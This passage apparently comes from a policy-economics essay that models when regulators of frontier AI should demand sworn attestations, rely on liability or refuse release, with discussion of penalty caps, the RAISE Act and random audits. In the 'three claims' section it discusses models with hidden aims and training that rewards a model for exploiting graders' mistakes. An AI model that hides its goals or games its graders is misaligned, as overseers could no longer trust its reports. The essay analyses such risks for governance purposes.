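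With liability added, attestation is the best of the three responses when *H* is between about 1,190 and 2,670, even if *s* is 0. But the benefit then comes entirely from the annotation. A regulator that published the annotation without asking for an oath would lose no honest developers, and its policy would be worth 95 − 0.032*H*. That is better than litigation alone at any level of harm, and better than the version with the oath. So if a signer cannot know whether a claim is true, the regulator should publish the annotation, leave liability in place and drop the oath on that claim. This assumes that the annotation doesn't mislead people into thinking the regulator has approved the model.

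Grossman also offers a reason to rely on liability when nobody can check a claim. A buyer may be unable to verify how well a car was built but can easily see whether it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdown can replace a statement about quality. A developer could likewise promise to pay for any harm its model contributes to. But the warranty works because Grossman assumes that the seller can pay and that the buyer does not affect the chance of a breakdown. These assumptions fit AI badly, because a developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, as Shavell's analysis of liability implies, and some users will try to cause one.

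The value of refusal also changes if the regulator can lift it. Suppose a delay reduces the benefit by 20%, and there is a 50% chance that new evidence will settle the claim by the end of the delay. If the claim proves true, the regulator allows the model's release. Refusal is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 95, or 38, instead of 0, and the threshold at which it becomes the best choice falls from 3,560 to about 1,980.

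If the evidence is certain to settle the claim, refusal is worth 76 and is the best response for any harm above 475. Attestation is then never the best response, because checking the claim is better than relying on a sworn statement. If no evidence can settle the claim, refusal is again worth 0 and the original thresholds apply. A regulator should therefore estimate the chance that a delay will produce an answer before deciding to delay.

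### When a false signature pays

The calculation takes *s* as given, but it depends partly on the penalty. A developer who knows that a claim is false gains by signing if

gain from signing > chance of proof × penalty.

The penalty clause in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) caps the fine at $1 million and bases the amount on the severity of the violation. If the chance of proving a violation is 10%, the expected fine for one violation is at most $100,000.

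Suppose a new model would bring in $50 million a year, and an honest answer would delay its launch by a week. The delay would lose about $1 million in revenue, ten times the expected fine. The penalty would have to be at least $10 million to remove the incentive to answer dishonestly. New York's first version of the RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendment cut both maximums by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains.

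Economic models often leave this problem out. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which studies how much AI suppliers spend on safety, assumes that sufficiently large fines make enforcement perfect. Under a $1 million cap, a company that expected to gain $2 million from one false statement would make it even if the statement were certain to be proved false.

A company that has to undo its violation also loses money. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits that check whether companies have removed certain data from their trained models. A company that fails the audit pays a fine and loses some of its model's performance when it removes the data. A regulator of safety claims could get a similar effect by withdrawing permission to sell the model. In the example, if proof came after two months and the company lost ten months of revenue, the expected loss would be about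 $4.3 million. Lying to save a week would no longer be profitable, but lying could still be profitable for a company whose only honest alternative was never to launch, because it would keep about $8 million from the first two months.

Larger penalties also frighten honest developers, because a court may wrongly find their claims false. Suppose release is worth $50 million to a developer, and a court would find 10% of false claims and 1% of true claims to be false. Any penalty between $500 million and $5 billion would then deter liars without deterring honest developers. But if the court also found 10% of true claims to be false, any penalty large enough to deter liars would deter honest developers too, so better evidence would help more than a larger fine.

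*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that would use test results to separate compliant providers from non-compliant ones. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which limits what it can charge according to how its model performs. The regulator offers only licences under which a non-compliant provider can expect to earn no more than the fee. In one experiment, two providers sold systems for telling land birds from waterbirds in photographs, and the fee was 15. The compliant provider's licence rose to the maximum of 250, while the other provider, whose model relied on the picture's background, could not recover its fee.

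In the calculation's terms, Singh and colleagues' scheme aims for *s* = 1 and *t* = 0. It works only if good and bad models perform differently on some test and providers know which kind they have. For many absence claims, neither condition holds.

### Three claims

The calculation gives very different answers for three statements a developer might make about the same model. The values of *s* and *t* below are guesses about what signers know, and the other values come from the first example.

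| Claim | *s* | *t* | Where attestation is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We ran these tests, and the list is complete" | 0.8 | 0.02 | *H* from about 59 to 11,640 |
| "With these tools, the model succeeds at this task less than 1% of the time" | 0.4 | 0.1 | *H* from about 594 to 3,560 |
| "The model has no hidden aims" | 0.1 | 0.1 | Nowhere |

An officer can check the first claim by asking the staff and reading the logs, so an oath should deter most false versions of it and few true ones. The promise that the list is complete matters a great deal. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a "persuasion game" in which a salesman or a regulated firm can withhold data but cannot falsify it. If the other side can detect that something is missing, it assumes the worst, so the firm does best to disclose everything.

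In a second version of the game, the buyer can absorb only some of the data, and the seller reports the most favourable results. A company whose regulator had time to read 300 results would send the 300 failures and leave out the engineer's 20 attempts. Milgrom's buyer expects this and allows for it when judging the report. A regulator who does not know how many tests exist is worse off, and so needs the sworn promise more. Milgrom mentioned this situation but did not analyse it.

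For this claim, *H* covers only harm that results from a developer misreporting its tests, because even honestly reported tests can miss a danger.

The second claim is narrower than "the model cannot help with a weapon", and an outsider can test it later if the developer has kept the weights and the tools. By the 3/*n* rule, about 300 independent failed attempts would support it. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which a seller can guarantee, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily verify. The second claim is more like the diamond's weight. The signer may still be wrong about kinds of attempt that nobody made, which is why *s* is only 0.4. A user with better tools could also do harm without making the claim false, so the regulator should not read it as a promise about every user.

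The officer may have no relevant knowledge to disclose about the third claim. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) treats an AI model's capability and alignment as the model's private information, hidden from the people who built it. In one favourable case, where more capable models are also less biased, designers can do as well as if they knew both. A regulator worried about a highly capable model with hidden aims can't assume that greater capability comes with less bias.

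Asking the model would not settle the matter either. Developers usually have no precise access to a model's beliefs, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out, so training based only on behaviour cannot directly reward the answers a model believes. Rewarding true answers would also reward honest ones if the graders were always right. But if a model learns to predict the graders' mistakes, training may reward it for exploiting those mistakes.

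The regulator can still ask the officer to swear to related facts, such as which searches for hidden aims the company ran and every sign of deception it found. For the claim itself, the regulator can either allow release with a flag and liability or refuse it. At the illustrative values, refusal is better once *H* exceeds about 2,970.

### What a sound scheme needs

Attestation works best when *s* and *c* are high and *t* is low. Each feature of a sound scheme should raise *s* or *c* or lower *t*.

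The statement should be narrow enough for an officer to know whether it is true. Grossman warned that a duty to disclose everything important can make sellers, for fear of lawsuits, produce so much material that buyers learn little from it. A buyer who needs only a few specific facts can ask for them.

The statement should also identify a single model. Singh and colleagues show that a checklist can fail even if each requirement on it would work alone. Suppose a provider must score at least 60 on each of two tests. One of its models scores 40 and 90, and the other scores 90 and 40. If the provider sends each request to one of the two models at random, it averages 65 on both tests and passes, although neither model would pass on its own.

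A named signer has a personal reason to check the facts before signing, so some people who would have made a false claim by mistake will refuse to sign instead. That personal reason matters because a fine paid by the company may cost the responsible officer nothing. New York's RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue, so only the state can bring a case under it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An officer there faces little risk under the act if the attorney general is busy with other work.

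The developer should keep an evidence file containing the weights, the tools and every test log. The file helps prosecutors, and it gives honest developers less to fear from signing because they can show what they did. California's five-year retention rule applies only to what a developer redacts from its published documents (copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so it would not cover 20 attempts that the company never wrote about.

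Witnesses can fill some of the gaps in a file, but the legislature removed contractors from the act's whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An outside specialist whom a company hires to attack its model may therefore have less protection than an employee who watches the attack.

An expiry date limits how long an undetected mistake can do harm. Suppose the harm from a false claim would accumulate evenly over two years, and a review after six months catches half of the false claims. The review then prevents half of the 75% of harm still to come, or 37.5% of the total. Some things need checking more often. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as a company's safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of the model's behaviour.

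The signer should also have to correct the statement as soon as the company learns that it is wrong. If this duty and the expiry date raised *c* from 0.2 to 0.5, attestation would be best from 380 to 5,700. California's act allows a developer to amend an incident report when it learns more, but does not require it. A duty to correct works only if an honest correction leaves the signer better off than silence, so the law should not penalize a signer who comes forward promptly, as Senate Bill 1047 would have ensured.

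Finally, the regulator should check some statements at random. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies contracts in which only one party sees the outcome and verifying it is expensive. If the parties must decide in advance which reports to check, they should check the ones that reduce what the reporter owes. For example, a company needs an audit only if it says it cannot repay its bond. This suggests checking AI developers who avoid extra duties by denying a dangerous capability, and accepting admissions without an audit.

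Townsend then showed that checking such reports only some of the time can be better still, because the threat of a check keeps people honest at a lower cost. Checks can be very rare if penalties can be severe enough, but a capped fine limits how rare they can be. If a false process claim gains the developer $1 million and a check always exposes it, the regulator must check at least one statement in ten with a $10 million fine, but every statement with a $1 million fine. Such checks work for test logs but much less well for absence claims, because Townsend's result depends on verification revealing the truth without error.

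The regulator can announce that it checks claims at random, but it must also give every category of claim a real chance of selection. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026), a developer who knows which areas an audit covers least shifts its safety work away from them, and the remaining harm is concentrated there.

### Where the calculation breaks down

A regulator rarely knows *p*. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI releases, uses similar numbers for what AI systems can do. Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so a panel of language models estimates them from benchmark results. A panel might also estimate *p*, but its estimate would still be a judgment.

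With *H* fixed at 1,000, litigation is best if *p* is below about 3%, attestation is best up to about 16%, and refusal is best above that. A regulator that knows only that *p* is between 1% and 20% cannot tell which is best. If it wants to avoid the worst possible outcome, it should refuse, because the other two responses can have negative values.

The regulator could instead try to limit its largest possible mistake. In the table, the size of a mistake is how much worse the chosen response does than the best response for the true value of *p*.

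| Response | Mistake if *p* is 1% | Mistake if *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation | 0 | 80 |
| Attestation | 6.7 | 24 |
| Refusal | 91 | 0 |

The largest mistake is by far the smallest under attestation. This is a reasonable argument for attestation when the regulator is very unsure how often claims are false, but it weakens if signers do not know whether the claims are true. With *s* and *t* both at 0.1, the largest mistake under attestation rises from 24 to 72, which is hardly better than under litigation.

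Catastrophes are harder to account for, because a single value of *H* does not show them. Suppose a false claim usually does harm of 100 but occasionally does harm of 1,000,000. The best response then depends almost entirely on the chance of the catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If the chance is one in 10,000, the average harm is about 200 and litigation is best. At one in 1,000, the average is about 1,100 and attestation is best. At one in 100, the average is about 10,100 and the regulator should refuse.

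The other values would probably change too. If lawsuits and a flag could prevent none of the harm from a catastrophe, *c* and *d* would both be 0, and refusal would become the best choice at 2,850 instead of 3,560.

The calculation also assumes that a refused model does no harm, but the developer may launch it in another country. Suppose half of the harm from a dangerous model then still reaches the regulator's public, while the benefits stay abroad. Refusal is now worth −0.025*H*. The value of attestation also falls, to 85.5 − 0.034*H*, because some developers who will not sign will launch elsewhere. Refusal is then best only if *H* is above 9,500.

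Governments may also weaken their rules to attract or keep developers. New York's governor pressed for much lower penalties before signing the RAISE Act, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), which called the resulting stakes "modest". That could equally reflect competition for companies or a wish to match California's rules.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, competition between companies generally raises spending on safety, because businesses that buy access to a model bear some of the cost of its errors and so prefer safer models. But the study covers lower-impact errors, not catastrophes. A customer has little reason to pay extra for protection against a biological weapon that would mostly hurt other people. For that risk, a regulator that wants to refuse would gain a good deal by persuading the other likely launch countries to refuse too, because the threshold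 would then fall from 9,500 back to about 3,560.
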